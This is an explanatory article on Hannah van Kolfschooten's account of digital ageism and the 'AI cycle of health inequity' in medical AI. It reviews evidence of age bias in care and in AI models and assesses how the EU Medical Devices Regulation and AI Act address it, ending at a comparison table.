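# Hannah van Kolfschooten on digital ageism and the AI cycle of health inequity

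## Who Hannah van Kolfschooten is and what digital ageism means

Digital ageism is age-related bias in new technology such as artificial intelligence (AI). It can come from a system's data, its design or the way people use it. In medicine, it might mean a diagnostic program that misses more disease in patients of 80 than in patients of 50, or a doctor who never offers an older patient a useful app. Hannah van Kolfschooten, a health-law scholar, argues that medical AI can pick up, repeat and strengthen the discrimination that older patients already face in care. She calls this loop the "AI cycle of health inequity". She holds that European Union (EU) law covers the part of the loop inside the product but not the part that arises in use.

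Van Kolfschooten's field is patients' rights. She defended her doctoral thesis, *Patients’ rights protection and artificial intelligence in the European Union* (2025), at the University of Amsterdam on 6 March 2025. It examines whether EU law protects patients well enough as algorithms spread through healthcare. She found that there is still little legislation aimed specifically at patients' rights, according to the university's Law Centre for Health and Life (2025). She stayed in Amsterdam as a researcher until December 2025 and is now a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Basel, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *How can radiology protect patients’ rights in era of AI?*. She also sits on the World Health Organization's (WHO's) advisory group on AI for health and works as an independent consultant for the non-profit Health Action International, according to her Women's Media Center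 profile. Her main text on ageism is *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* (2023), an article in the Journal of Law and the Biosciences.

In that article she defines ageism as stereotypes, negative attitudes and discrimination toward older people based on chronological age. Robert Butler coined the word in 1969 for systematic stereotyping of and discrimination against people "because they are old". The WHO's current definition, which the American Medical Association has adopted, is wider and covers prejudice against younger people as well as older people. A surgeon who dismisses a patient of 25 as too young to be seriously ill would be ageist under the WHO's definition but not under van Kolfschooten's.

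Health inequity, her other basic term, means systematic differences in health between population groups that are avoidable and therefore unfair. It is an inequity if doctors miss heart attacks in older people because the textbook symptoms are those of younger patients, but not if older people have more heart disease because arteries age.

An AI medical device is AI software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment advice. Van Kolfschooten gives examples already on the EU market: programs that detect nodules on chest scans and track their growth, smart hearing aids, and cameras that check for eye disease without needing an operator's judgement. Because people use more healthcare as they age, she expects the typical patient for these devices to be old.

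### Ageism in care before any AI

Van Kolfschooten's cycle starts with existing discrimination, so her argument depends on evidence from ordinary care. The broadest evidence comes from *Global reach of ageism on older persons' health* (Chang, Kannoth and colleagues, 2020), a Yale-led review that searched 14 databases for quantitative research on ageism and health from 1969 to 2017. It included studies of people aged 50 or over that either controlled for age and other relevant factors or compared age-matched groups. That left 422 studies from 45 countries, with more than 7 million participants. Ageism was linked to significantly worse health in 95.5% of the studies and in 74.0% of the 1,159 associations they tested.

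The lower figure is the better guide, since a study needed only one significant association to count toward the higher one. Van Kolfschooten and Chang and colleagues all call the link strong, but a count of significant results measures how often a link appears, not how large it is. The team could not pool the results into a single estimate because the studies measured such different outcomes. About two thirds of the studies were observational, so most of the data do not support the causal phrase "ageism led to."

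Much of the review also covers matters outside the clinic, including hiring, early retirement and what older people believe about their own ageing. Two of its eleven areas of health are directly relevant to medical AI. Denial of care was the most heavily researched and the least consistent, with 63.0% of associations significant. One study in that area followed 9,105 hospital patients and found that staff withheld life-sustaining treatment more often from older patients, even after the researchers accounted for prognosis and patients' wishes.

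The evidence on clinical trials is much more uniform. All 49 studies of the subject, and 94.4% of the 74 associations in them, indicated that trials excluded older people. For example, 49.0% of the Parkinson's disease trials in an international registry excluded older patients, although the disease is more common in later life. The exclusion of older people from trials is probably the review's most important finding for van Kolfschooten's purposes, because a system trained on trial data will have the same gap.

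She uses breast cancer treatment as an example of bias among individual doctors. She writes that several studies found health professionals less likely to recommend surgery for older patients than for otherwise identical younger ones. The results of the original experiments are more mixed. Madan (2001), in *Ageism in medical students' treatment recommendations*, gave 116 second-year medical students a questionnaire about eight patients with breast cancer at a similar stage. The patients differed in age (59 or over versus 31 or under), race and marital status. The students recommended breast-conserving treatment for 86% of the younger patients and 66% of the older ones, and mastectomy for the rest. When a patient had already chosen mastectomy, they advised breast reconstruction for 95% of the younger women and 65% of the older ones.

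That is a large age bias, but the students were steering older women toward the more drastic operation, and nobody in the experiment went without surgery. Chang and colleagues summarise this and two related experiments as older patients being "denied treatment", which is true only of breast-conserving treatment.

A later study matches van Kolfschooten's wording more closely. *Is there evidence of age bias in breast cancer health care professionals* (2022) surveyed 46 breast cancer professionals about treatment recommendations, tested 31 for unconscious associations and interviewed 20. The professionals were less likely to recommend surgery for older patients. Some assumed that older women were more afraid, or less willing to take part in decisions. The sample is small, but the participants treat the disease, whereas Madan's were second-year students.

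The usual alternative to surgery in Britain is primary endocrine therapy, which treats the tumour with hormone-acting drugs alone. Morgan, Walters and Collins (2017) point out in *What influences healthcare professionals' treatment preferences for older women* that guidelines reserve it for patients with another serious illness or a short life expectancy, and that age should play no part. *The decision-making process for senior cancer patients* covers 1,098 women over 70 at 51 British hospitals, about 78% of whom had surgery. Other illnesses, large tumours and difficulty with daily tasks all made surgery less likely. Despite the guidelines, so did greater age in the same statistical model. However, the model did not include what the women wanted, and some may have preferred to avoid an operation.

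Professional judgement does seem to explain some of the gap. Neal (2022), in *Age Bias in the Treatment of Older Women with Breast Cancer*, found that interventions against age bias reduced age-based decisions. If a short intervention can change a recommendation while the patient's health stays the same, the original recommendation was not based on health alone.

### From digital ageism to medical devices

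The idea that technology could carry such patterns forward predates van Kolfschooten's work on it. *Digital Ageism* (Chu, Nyrup and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term for age bias in technology such as AI and distinguished two kinds of harm. Harms of allocation concern who gets resources and opportunities, such as a treatment or a job advertisement. Harms of representation concern how society pictures a group.

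Chu and colleagues then joined the two in a "cycle of injustice", a term they took from earlier work on AI ethics. In rough outline, people picture older adults as unwell and bad with technology, so designers leave them out of research and product development. The products companies do make for them mostly manage illness, so they gather data chiefly from older people in poor health. People who are offline leave hardly any data. Developers see a market of sick people in the data and build more health products. Older adults find little else that suits them, the digital divide widens, and the original stereotype looks confirmed. In a follow-up, *Examining the technology-mediated cycles of injustice that contribute to digital ageism*, the group studied seven widely used collections of facial images to document the data step of this cycle.

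In *AI ageism*, the sociologist Stypinska (2022) proposed a broader concept, "AI ageism", which has five forms: biased algorithms and datasets, the prejudices of people who work in AI, the absence of old age from debate about AI, discriminatory effects on age groups, and the exclusion of older people as users. She distrusts the word "bias", which is borrowed from computer science, because she thinks it can reduce social inequality to a technical fault. By then, the WHO had published a policy brief, "Ageism in AI for health" (2022). According to Stypinska, the WHO warned in it that unchecked AI may perpetuate existing ageism and undermine the quality of older people's health and social care.

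When van Kolfschooten's article came out in December 2023, the term, the loop and the warning about health already existed. Her division between technical bias (from the data or the model) and contextual bias (from deployment and use) also closely resembles earlier work by Chu and colleagues, who considered biased data and design choices alongside the context of use. She adds a focus on medical devices and EU law, whereas Chu and colleagues wrote about technology in general and treated law briefly. Van Kolfschooten follows the loop through a regulated product, from the data to the consulting room, and asks where EU rules apply to it. She presents age as a test case and thinks the cycle applies to other groups too.

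Van Kolfschooten covers general medical AI, meant for patients of any age, and leaves out technology made for elderly care, or "gerontechnology". That scope suits a legal study of ordinary medical devices. But products aimed at older people drive much of the loop that Chu and colleagues describe, since they supply the skewed data and perpetuate the stereotype. Because she excludes these products, van Kolfschooten's cycle has to depend on other sources of bias, mainly trials and clinicians.

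### Who counts as older

Van Kolfschooten deliberately does not specify the age at which a patient becomes "older", to avoid adding to harmful stereotyping. One argument for this choice is that older people differ too much for a single label to describe them well. Chu and colleagues cite a survey of 17 European countries in which 52% of people aged 65 and over did not use the internet, compared with 92% of those aged 80 to 84.

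Fixed age cutoffs can also harm patients. Talcott and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 records of breast cancer patients to study the use of radiation after breast-conserving surgery. Among patients with a higher risk of recurrence, for whom radiation is standard care, those aged 70 were nearly twice as likely to miss it as those aged 69, according to ecancer's *Study finds large gap in breast cancer treatment recommendations*. Many guidelines use 70 as a cutoff, but "there's nothing magical about that number", Talcott told Healio in *Age bias found in adjuvant therapy recommendations for women* (2023).

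A regulator who wants to test a device for age bias has to decide which age groups to compare. Van Kolfschooten faults EU device law for treating all adults as one group, but her article gives no guidance on how to divide them. The researchers she and others rely on used different cutoffs. Chang and colleagues started at 50 and Madan at 59. The *EBCC-15 manifesto*, a recent statement by breast cancer specialists and patient advocates, uses 70 while acknowledging that individual experiences vary widely.

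The choice of age cutoff can determine whether a bias is visible. Suppose, with invented figures, that a maker tests a nodule detector on 1,000 patients who have nodules. It finds them in 95% of the 600 patients under 65, 95% of the 300 aged 65 to 74, and 75% of the 100 aged 75 or over. The overall rate is 93%, which looks fine. If the maker groups together all patients aged 65 or over, their rate is 90%, and a reviewer might well accept the five-point gap from the younger group. The 20-point gap appears only if the maker splits the patients at 75.

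One way to avoid a threshold is to report performance in narrow age bands, or as a curve across all ages, without labelling anyone old. That would respect van Kolfschooten's reason for refusing a threshold, and it is close to how Talcott's team found the drop between 69 and 70. But it requires more patients. With 100 people in the oldest group, the 75% in the example has a margin of error of about eight or nine points either way. Splitting them into four bands of 25 roughly doubles that margin. Somebody then has to decide how many very old patients a maker must recruit, and that rule will have to specify an age.

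### Age beside race and gender

Van Kolfschooten also claims that discussion of AI ethics concentrates on race and gender while age bias goes "largely unnoticed and unchallenged". She finds this odd because a Eurobarometer survey on discrimination in the EU ranked ageism as the most prevalent type. Chu and colleagues offer some support for her claim. They searched 146 AI ethics documents from governments, companies and other organisations, and found that only 34 mentioned ageism as a bias. Of those, 19 just listed "age" among protected characteristics. They don't report matching counts for race or gender, so their search shows that age gets little attention, but not how much less it gets than race or gender.

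In *The Uneven Politics of AI Bias*, Belotti, Fernández-Ardèvol and colleagues (2026) used semi-structured interviews to compare how five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Jasper and Perplexity) treated gender and age. The chatbots often resisted assigning a gender to fictional users and added disclaimers about bias, but they readily assigned the same users an age range. They linked youth with creativity and digital skill, and later life with tradition and limitation. They also described similar functions as "tips" for younger users and "assistance" for older ones.

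This supports van Kolfschooten's point about attention fairly well. The developers of a chatbot that declines to guess a user's gender probably worried about sexism, but they seem to have worried less about age. However, the comparison leaves out race and rests on qualitative interviews with general-purpose chatbots. A nodule detector can't be interviewed, so finding out whether it misses more disease in old lungs than in young ones requires test data.

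## How bias enters medical AI and returns to the clinic

Van Kolfschooten divides the life of a medical AI system into three stages: developers collect data, they build and test a model, and then clinicians and patients use the product. She describes eight biases. The three in the data and the three in the modelling are technical, and the two in the application are contextual.

### Bias in the data and the model

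Historical bias arises when the data describe a world that has since changed. In 2015, 24.5% of EU respondents aged 65 to 74 said they had looked for health information online in the previous three months. By 2022 the figure was 36.16%. A system trained on the 2015 survey would underestimate how many older patients might use an online service.

Representation bias means that the training data contain too few people from some group, as when developers rely on clinical trials that left older patients out. The problem extends beyond trials. In *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets*, Park, Bernstein and colleagues (2021) examined 92 collections of facial images. Only five documented an age range that included people over 65, and only one included people over 85. Most had no information about age, so the real coverage may be somewhat better. These weren't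 medical datasets, but some medical devices use face or voice recognition to diagnose and monitor patients.

Phones and health apps could supply more data on older people, but Stypińska and Franke (2023) point out in *AI revolution in healthcare and medicine and the (re-)emergence of inequalities* that the older adults who use them tend to be relatively healthy and well off. A dataset can therefore include many 80-year-olds without accurately representing that age group.

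Measurement bias means that the data are wrong. Suppose doctors attribute breathlessness in patients of 85 to old age and never test for heart failure. The records then show no heart failure, and a model trained on them treats breathlessness at 85 as harmless. Collecting more records of this kind would only repeat the mistake. The same fault can affect the "ground truth", the reference answers a maker uses to check its device. Radiologists often supply these answers, and van Kolfschooten notes that their labels may also carry age bias. A check against biased labels can miss the same bias in the device.

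In the modelling stage, algorithmic bias enters when developers build in a misleading variable or proxy. A program that advises on breast cancer treatment might use age as a proxy for willingness to have surgery. It could then advise against surgery for a 78-year-old woman who wants it, because other women her age declined.

Aggregation bias comes from using one model for groups in whom the same disease looks different. A heart attack detector trained on the typical symptoms of younger adults will miss older adults whose symptoms are atypical. Evaluation bias comes from testing a tool on people who don't resemble the patients it is meant for. Van Kolfschooten's example is a device for late-stage Alzheimer's disease tested on people in the earliest, preclinical stage. A simpler case would be a tool for all adults tested only on people under 65.

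The eight types overlap, so the list works better as a checklist than as a strict classification. Van Kolfschooten counts the exclusion of older people from trials both as a source of representation bias and as an example of systemic bias, which belongs to the application stage. Similarly, a radiologist's prejudice is a human bias, but it becomes a technical one once it is in the labels.

### Bias in use

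Systemic bias comes from the way institutions work. A hospital might require patients to enter their symptoms in an online system before an AI tool assesses them. Even if the tool were equally accurate at every age, it could help older patients less because fewer of them would end up using it.

The size of this problem depends on how many older people are offline, and the figures have changed quickly. Van Kolfschooten cites 2022 Eurostat data showing that 35.55% of people aged 65 to 74 had never used the internet, compared with 10.37% of all respondents over 16. Eurostat's *Digital economy and society statistics* (2026) reports that only 4% of people aged 16 to 74 did not use the internet at all in 2025. In Germany, 10% of people aged 65 to 74 had never been online, according to national statistics reported in osna.fm's *Over 2.1 Million Adults Still Have Never Used the Internet*.

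She also writes that the digital divide between younger and older people is growing, but this is no longer true of basic internet use. *The digital divide in later life* (Romano, 2026) summarises an analysis of Eurostat data that found the gap between people aged 65 to 74 and the general adult population narrowed between 2013 and 2025. Large differences between countries remain, and older users do less online.

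Online banking is probably a better guide to who can manage a hospital portal, since both involve logging in and handling sensitive information. In 2025, 61% of internet users aged 65 to 74 banked online, compared with 78% of those aged 25 to 64 (Eurostat, *Digitalisation in Europe*, 2026). The gap is much wider for generative AI, which 7% of people aged 65 to 74 had used in the previous three months, compared with 64% of those aged 16 to 24 (Eurostat, *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals*, 2026).

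These surveys only cover people up to age 74. Belgium's statistical office first surveyed people aged 75 to 89 in 2024 and found that 35% had never used the internet, according to The Brussels Times' *One-third of over-74s have never been online*. That is almost the same share van Kolfschooten reported for Europeans about a decade younger. One country can't represent the whole EU, but the offline population seems to have become smaller and older.

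Human bias, the last of the eight, arises when people decide whether to use a tool and how to interpret its output. A doctor might not offer an older patient a useful app because they assume the patient wouldn't understand it. Experiments have found that clinicians' treatment recommendations, including for surgery, vary with the patient's age. Their recommendations about technology probably do too, but the experiments are only indirect evidence of this.

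### How errors return to the data

Van Kolfschooten describes a cycle in which ageist beliefs keep older people out of trials, so the datasets contain too few of them and the tools perform worse for them. The poor results then reinforce the beliefs. A doctor who sees a tool fail in older patients might conclude that such patients are hard to diagnose, or that the technology isn't suited to them. Errors can also pass directly into the next system through the records developers use to train it.

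To illustrate the second route, suppose a tool finds 90% of cases in younger patients and 70% in older ones. If its maker tests it on patients who have the disease, 80% of whom are younger, its overall sensitivity (the share of true cases it finds) is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%. As with the nodule detector, the average doesn't show the gap between the two groups.

A hospital then uses the tool on 1,000 older patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The tool finds 70 and misses 30. If nothing else detects those 30, and there are no false alarms, the hospital's records show a prevalence of 7% instead of 10%. If developers train the next version on these records, its training data will label 30 sick people as healthy. If they also test the original tool on these records, it will score 100% in older patients, because the records include only the cases it found.

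This result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else detects the missed cases. Some of the 30 will get worse and come back, and another doctor will find the disease and correct the record. The loop should therefore be weaker for illnesses that eventually become obvious than for those that can stay undiagnosed until the patient dies.

False alarms, by contrast, can make a disease look more common in old age than it is. Suppose the tool also flags 5% of the 900 healthy older patients, and nobody checks the results. That adds 45 false cases, so the records show 115 cases and a prevalence of 11.5%, above the true 10%. A biased tool can therefore lead to too much treatment of older people as well as too little.

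### When a difference between ages is bias

An obvious objection is that age matters in medicine. Many diseases become more common with age, so a tool that flags more patients of 80 than of 50 may simply be right. Different outputs for different ages are not in themselves bias. The fair comparison is between patients who have the same true condition, and for missed disease it uses two formulas:

Sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

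Sensitivity gap = sensitivity in younger patients − sensitivity in older patients

In the invented example, the gap is 90% − 70% = 20 percentage points. A negative result would mean younger patients fare worse. Researchers call the size of this gap the "equal opportunity difference", and Drukker, Armato and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity*, treat anything above 10 points as bias. They also use a second measure, which averages the gap in sensitivity with the gap in false alarms among patients without the condition. This second measure would detect bias in a tool that finds disease equally well at all ages but gives false alarms far more often for older people.

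Removing age from the model is a poor remedy. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* that a model forced to ignore age entirely loses real clinical information. In their tests on two public collections of chest X-rays, models with ordinary training used age as a shortcut. Because disease is more common in older patients, the models tended to label patients who looked old as diseased and patients who looked young as healthy. This led to more false alarms in older patients and more missed disease in younger ones.

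The team compared ways of reducing this effect in models that detect an enlarged heart. With ordinary training, rates of true and false positives changed by about 32% per decade of age on their measure. Training the model to hide age reduced this to about 22%. But when the training patients were much younger than the test patients, the situation that worries van Kolfschooten, the figure returned to 32%. The team's own method penalises only the simple trend linking age to the model's errors and leaves other age information alone. With this method, the change per decade was about 18% under normal conditions and 23% under the strongest age mismatch, with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

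A sensitivity gap shows that a tool performs unequally, but not why. If a disease is harder to see in older lungs and neither better data nor better design would help, the gap is not an inequity in van Kolfschooten's sense, though doctors would still need to know about it.

Treatment advice is harder to test because there is often no single correct answer. One option is to vary the patient's apparent age and see whether the advice changes, as *MedVoiceBias* (2025) did with six language models that take speech as input. When the models answered directly, four of the six recommended surgery at significantly different rates by age. The largest difference was in Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, which recommended it for 85.3% of young patients and 73.5% of elderly ones. Asking the models to reason step by step made the average difference slightly smaller, but five of the six then varied with age, and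 Qwen2.5-3B recommended surgery more often for elderly patients. This instability suggests that the age differences don't have a sound medical reason.

### Age gaps in recent systems

Drukker and colleagues provide the clearest recent figures on sensitivity. They tested nine models that grade COVID-19 lung damage on chest X-rays from 814 patients, which the developers had no access to. Five models were less sensitive for patients aged 85 or over than for those aged 50 to 64, by more than the 10-point limit. Seven models exceeded the limit for patients under 30, and the largest gap, 26 points, was in this group. On the second measure, eight models exceeded the limit for patients aged 85 or over, mostly because of false alarms. Only 33 patients were that old, so the estimates for them are rough.

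Other studies report AUROC, the probability that a tool ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures ranking, so a gap in AUROC can't be read as a gap in sensitivity. Still, several systems rank older patients less well:

- A 2026 model that predicts death within 30 days in intensive care scored 0.853 for 1,840 patients aged 80 or over and 0.955 for 1,968 aged 18 to 49, according to *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction*.
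- A 2025 program that looks for weak pumping of the heart in electrocardiograms (ECGs) scored 0.884 at 65 or over and 0.940 below 65, as *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* reports.
- A 2025 X-ray model scored 0.849 at 65 or over and 0.930 below 65 when telling COVID-19 from other viral pneumonia. The margins of error overlap. In separating pneumonia from healthy lungs, the same model did about equally well in both groups, according to *Differentiation of COVID-19 from other types of viral pneumonia and severity scoring*.

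The usual explanation for worse performance in older patients is that their cases are more complicated. *Development and Validation of a Dynamic Real-Time Risk Prediction Model* suggests this for another intensive-care system, which performed significantly better for patients under 65. This is plausible because outcomes are harder to predict for someone with four illnesses than for someone with one. But it remains a guess until someone tests it against the alternative that the training data were poor.

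Medical AI doesn't always perform worse in older patients. A 2026 system that predicts poor blood supply to the heart scored 0.941 in patients under 50, 0.947 in those from 50 to 70 and 0.938 in those over 70, according to *Bionic Wearable ECG with Multimodal Large Language Models*. Performance can also vary with age and sex together. In *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection*, an ECG model's F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) was lowest in women over 75, at 0.868, compared with 0.911 in men under 40.

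Medical AI is sometimes less accurate for younger people. In *Benchmarking large language models for personalized, biomarker-based health intervention recommendations*, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had an accuracy of 0.67 for young users and 0.78 for geriatric ones. However, the questions about older users involved common heart and joint diseases, while those about the other groups involved rarer hormonal disorders.

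Breast imaging is a better example. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, studied models that outline tumours in MRI scans, using 1,506 cases. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the experts' outline, the average score was 0.730 for patients aged 40 or under and 0.770 for those aged 55 or over. This gap appeared even though the training data contained equal numbers from each age group, and balancing easy and hard cases didn't remove it. The younger patients' tumours were larger and more varied. So adding more patients from the disadvantaged group, the usual remedy for representation bias, may not be enough.

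The results support van Kolfschooten's claim that performance often varies with age, but they don't show that older patients always get the worse result. Most of these systems are research models, so the figures can't show how large the gaps are in products that hospitals buy.

### Which links of the cycle have evidence

The evidence is strongest for the start of the cycle. Trials exclude older people, and some datasets barely include them. The evidence that these gaps in the data affect AI performance is weaker, because many studies find an age gap in performance but few isolate its cause.

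The best evidence that bias returns to new data comes from a further experiment by Parikh and colleagues. They trained one model on outlines drawn by experts and another on outlines drawn by an existing AI system, which was already less accurate for younger patients. The gap between the age groups was 0.040 in the first model and 0.066 in the second, an increase of 66%. The second model had learned the existing system's bias and made it worse. This bias disadvantaged younger patients, the reverse of digital ageism, but the mechanism is the one van Kolfschooten's argument requires. However, the experiment covered only a single step in a laboratory, and the team reported the statistical significance of each gap but not of the increase.

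The same team showed how bad reference labels distort an audit. When they checked the expert-trained model against the machine-made outlines, its age gap looked 40% larger than it was. In the invented example above, bad records hid the gap. A maker who tests against flawed labels can't know in advance whether they will exaggerate a gap or hide it.

The link from poor results to stronger stereotypes has the least support. Supporting it would require evidence that clinicians think less of older patients, or offer them less, after seeing a tool fail. Nobody appears to have measured the whole cycle, which would mean following a tool in real hospitals through several rounds of retraining while tracking errors by age, the diagnoses that doctors later corrected, and who was offered the tool. Until then, the cycle is a reasonable hypothesis, with much stronger evidence for some links than for others.

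### Harm to other groups

Van Kolfschooten applies a similar account to other patients in an opinion piece on Health Action International's website. She wrote it with Pin Lean Lau, a lecturer in bio-law at Brunel Law School, and Janneke van Oirschot, who coordinates the organisation's AI and medicines programme. They describe three ways in which AI can cause discrimination in health. Developers may train it on biased data, as with skin cancer tools that perform worse for people of colour. Its design may exclude people who lack digital skills or don't speak the language. And its use may be unfair, for instance if only rich hospitals can afford it.

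This division doesn't quite match the three stages in her article, which counts poor digital literacy as a problem of application rather than design. The label affects who people expect to fix the problem. If a patient can't see test results without a smartphone, for example, the manufacturer could redesign the product or the hospital could post a letter.

The piece also covers harms that have little to do with wrong diagnoses. For an undocumented person, a leak of health data could lead to a confrontation with the police. People with mental health problems might get AI therapy as an "easy fix" that leaves them more anxious and lonely. In care homes, monitoring tools may further limit residents' power to make their own decisions. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues present these as risks and don't measure how often they occur. Comparing error rates can miss such harms. A monitor could detect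 every fall in a care home, leaving no sensitivity gap, and staff could still use it to stop residents from going for a walk.

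## What medical device law and the AI Act do about age bias

Two EU laws set most of the rules for AI medical devices. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) governs the safety and performance of medical products, from plasters and pacemakers to software. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, governs AI in many sectors. Van Kolfschooten studied the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, so some of her conclusions need updating. She also writes that the MDR has applied since May 2022, but it has applied since May 2021.

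### How a device reaches the market

The manufacturer first declares the device's intended purpose, including which patients it is for. That purpose determines whether software counts as a medical device. A program sold to find lung nodules does, but a step counter sold for fitness usually doesn't.

The intended purpose also determines the risk class. In van Kolfschooten's summary, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. Software that monitors vital signs such as heart rate is in class IIb, and software whose advice could cause death or irreversible harm is in class III. Everything else is in class I. Most AI devices are in class IIa or higher, so their makers need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks and certifies devices.

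The maker then carries out a clinical evaluation, which gathers evidence that the device works for its declared purpose and patients. The notified body reviews this evidence, the technical documentation and the maker's risk management system. If they meet the MDR's requirements, it issues a certificate, and the maker can add the CE mark and sell the device throughout the EU. The maker must then monitor the device's performance, report serious incidents and tell the notified body about changes that could affect safety.

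Van Kolfschooten accepts that this procedure can reveal age bias. A nodule detector that misses cancers in 80-year-old patients has a performance fault, and a notified body could refuse to certify it. The MDR also requires makers to limit bias in their clinical investigations, for example by randomising patients, but "bias" here mainly means statistical bias. A trial that enrols only patients under 65 can randomise them properly and still provide no evidence about 80-year-olds.

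### Eight criticisms of the MDR

Van Kolfschooten makes eight criticisms of the MDR, two of which concern the data stage of her cycle. The first is that makers don't have to disclose their ground truth (the reference answers) or the clinical guidelines behind it, so outsiders can't check whether the radiologists who labelled the scans overlooked disease in older patients. The second is that makers must give notified bodies detailed clinical evidence while keeping patients' health data confidential under data protection law, and the MDR doesn't explain how to do both. Makers also have commercial reasons to share as little as possible. A notified body may therefore lack the records it needs to check results for one age group.

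Three more criticisms concern the modelling stage, when makers build and test the device:

- **Adults as one group.** The MDR distinguishes adults, children and infants, but it doesn't require separate results for different ages of adult. The maker of the invented nodule detector described earlier could report its good overall result without mentioning how much it misses in the oldest patients.
- **Scarce expertise.** Checking a large dataset and an opaque algorithm takes time and technical skill. EU health ministers were already worried about the capacity of notified bodies in 2022.
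- **No guidance on assessing bias.** Each notified body decides for itself how to look for bias. Van Kolfschooten warns that makers could shop around for the most lenient one, though she doesn't give an example of this happening.

The last three concern the application stage. Only the makers of implantable and class III devices have to publish a summary of safety and performance in EUDAMED, the EU's device database, so a doctor can't look up how well a class IIa device works in 80-year-old patients.

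Some devices also keep learning after approval. A program that predicts how patients will respond to treatment could learn from existing inequalities in care and begin to predict worse outcomes for older people. Correcting this can be slow because the notified body may require a new assessment.

Finally, the MDR largely ignores how people use a device. It doesn't regulate whether a doctor offers it to an older patient or explains it properly. This is van Kolfschooten's most fundamental criticism, because better guidance and stricter reporting could fix most of the other problems, but a doctor's decision not to offer a device falls outside a law about devices. She acknowledges that the EU has limited power here, since member states run their own health systems.

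### What the AI Act requires of the data

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, such as the MDR, and needs a check by a notified body. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes emergency triage. Most AI medical devices qualify only through Annex I.

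Van Kolfschooten found three useful kinds of requirement in the 2021 proposal. Article 10 set standards for data, Article 13 required makers to tell users about possible biases and performance for specific groups, and other provisions required human and regulatory oversight. She concluded that these rules would reduce technical bias but would not address contextual bias, such as doctors' stereotypes and differences in digital skills. She also objected that the data rules didn't name age as a characteristic to check.

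The adopted version of Article 10 sets a weaker standard for data quality than the proposal did. The proposal required data to be "representative, free of errors, and complete". The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and free of errors "to the best extent possible".

But the current text is quite specific about bias. Providers (the companies that develop or market a system) must examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This covers the feedback in van Kolfschooten's cycle, so a provider that retrains its system on hospital records should look for cases that the earlier version missed. Article 10 still doesn't mention age or specify which groups to compare.

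The provider's duty also depends on the tool's intended purpose. Van Kolfschooten illustrates this with a tool that predicts whether COVID-19 patients need intubation. Suppose the provider declares that it is intended only for white men aged 45 to 65 in well-funded hospitals. The data then have to represent only those men, so the provider can leave out women and everyone over 65. A doctor treating a man of 80 either can't use the tool or uses it without evidence that it works at his age. In the second case, the doctor becomes responsible for judging its safety instead of the provider.

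The adopted Act limits this tactic a little, because its definition of intended purpose, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes promotional and sales materials as well as the instructions for use. A company can't declare a tool for men of 45 to 65 in the manual and advertise it for all adults. A narrow declaration also shrinks the market, so makers probably have more reason to declare a device for "adults" and test it on few older people. With a narrow label, doctors at least know that nobody has tested the tool on older patients.

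### Using health data to find bias

Checking a device for age bias usually requires sensitive data. Age isn't generally a special category of data under EU data protection law, but health information is, and comparing a device's sensitivity across age groups requires knowing which patients had the disease. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to correct bias.

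*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems ("deployers"), such as hospitals. The new Article 4a allows the processing only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, wouldn't work. The EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep the "strictly necessary" test, according to the National Law Review.

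A hospital can therefore compare a tool's errors across age groups, but Article 4a doesn't oblige it to. The article also bars the hospital from giving other parties access to the sensitive data it processes under this permission. This is a serious limit because one hospital may have too few very old patients for a reliable comparison, and pooling records with other hospitals would need a different legal basis. Article 4a also doesn't seem to solve the problem van Kolfschooten raises, that notified bodies lack data, because they are outside parties.

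### What hospitals have to do

The adopted AI Act regulates bias in the application stage to some extent, although van Kolfschooten wrote that the proposal left it unregulated. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a hospital must follow the instructions for a high-risk system, have competent and trained people oversee it, and monitor how it works. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. A hospital that finds its nodule detector repeatedly missing disease in patients over 80 would probably have to stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities.

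These duties do little for a patient who never gets the tool. If a doctor doesn't offer an 85-year-old woman an app because of her age, the hospital hasn't necessarily violated the instructions for use. The hospital must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but those logs cover the patients who used the system, so they wouldn't show who missed out.

Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, is the rule that comes closest to addressing human bias. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026, they only have to take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a specific level. The European Union justified the change partly by citing the burden on smaller businesses. The measures must take into account the people on whom staff will use the system, which gives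 a hospital some reason to discuss older patients in its training, but it could meet the duty without mentioning ageism.

### Protections that most medical devices escape

Several of the AI Act's other protections apply only to uses listed in Annex III. The table compares an ordinary AI medical device, such as a nodule detector that a notified body must assess, with an emergency triage tool.

| Provision | Stage of the cycle | Ordinary AI medical device | Emergency triage tool |
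|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10: examine data for bias | Data and modelling | Yes | Yes |
| Article 4: support staff's AI literacy | Application | Yes | Yes |
| Article 26: follow instructions, oversee and monitor | Application | Yes | Yes |
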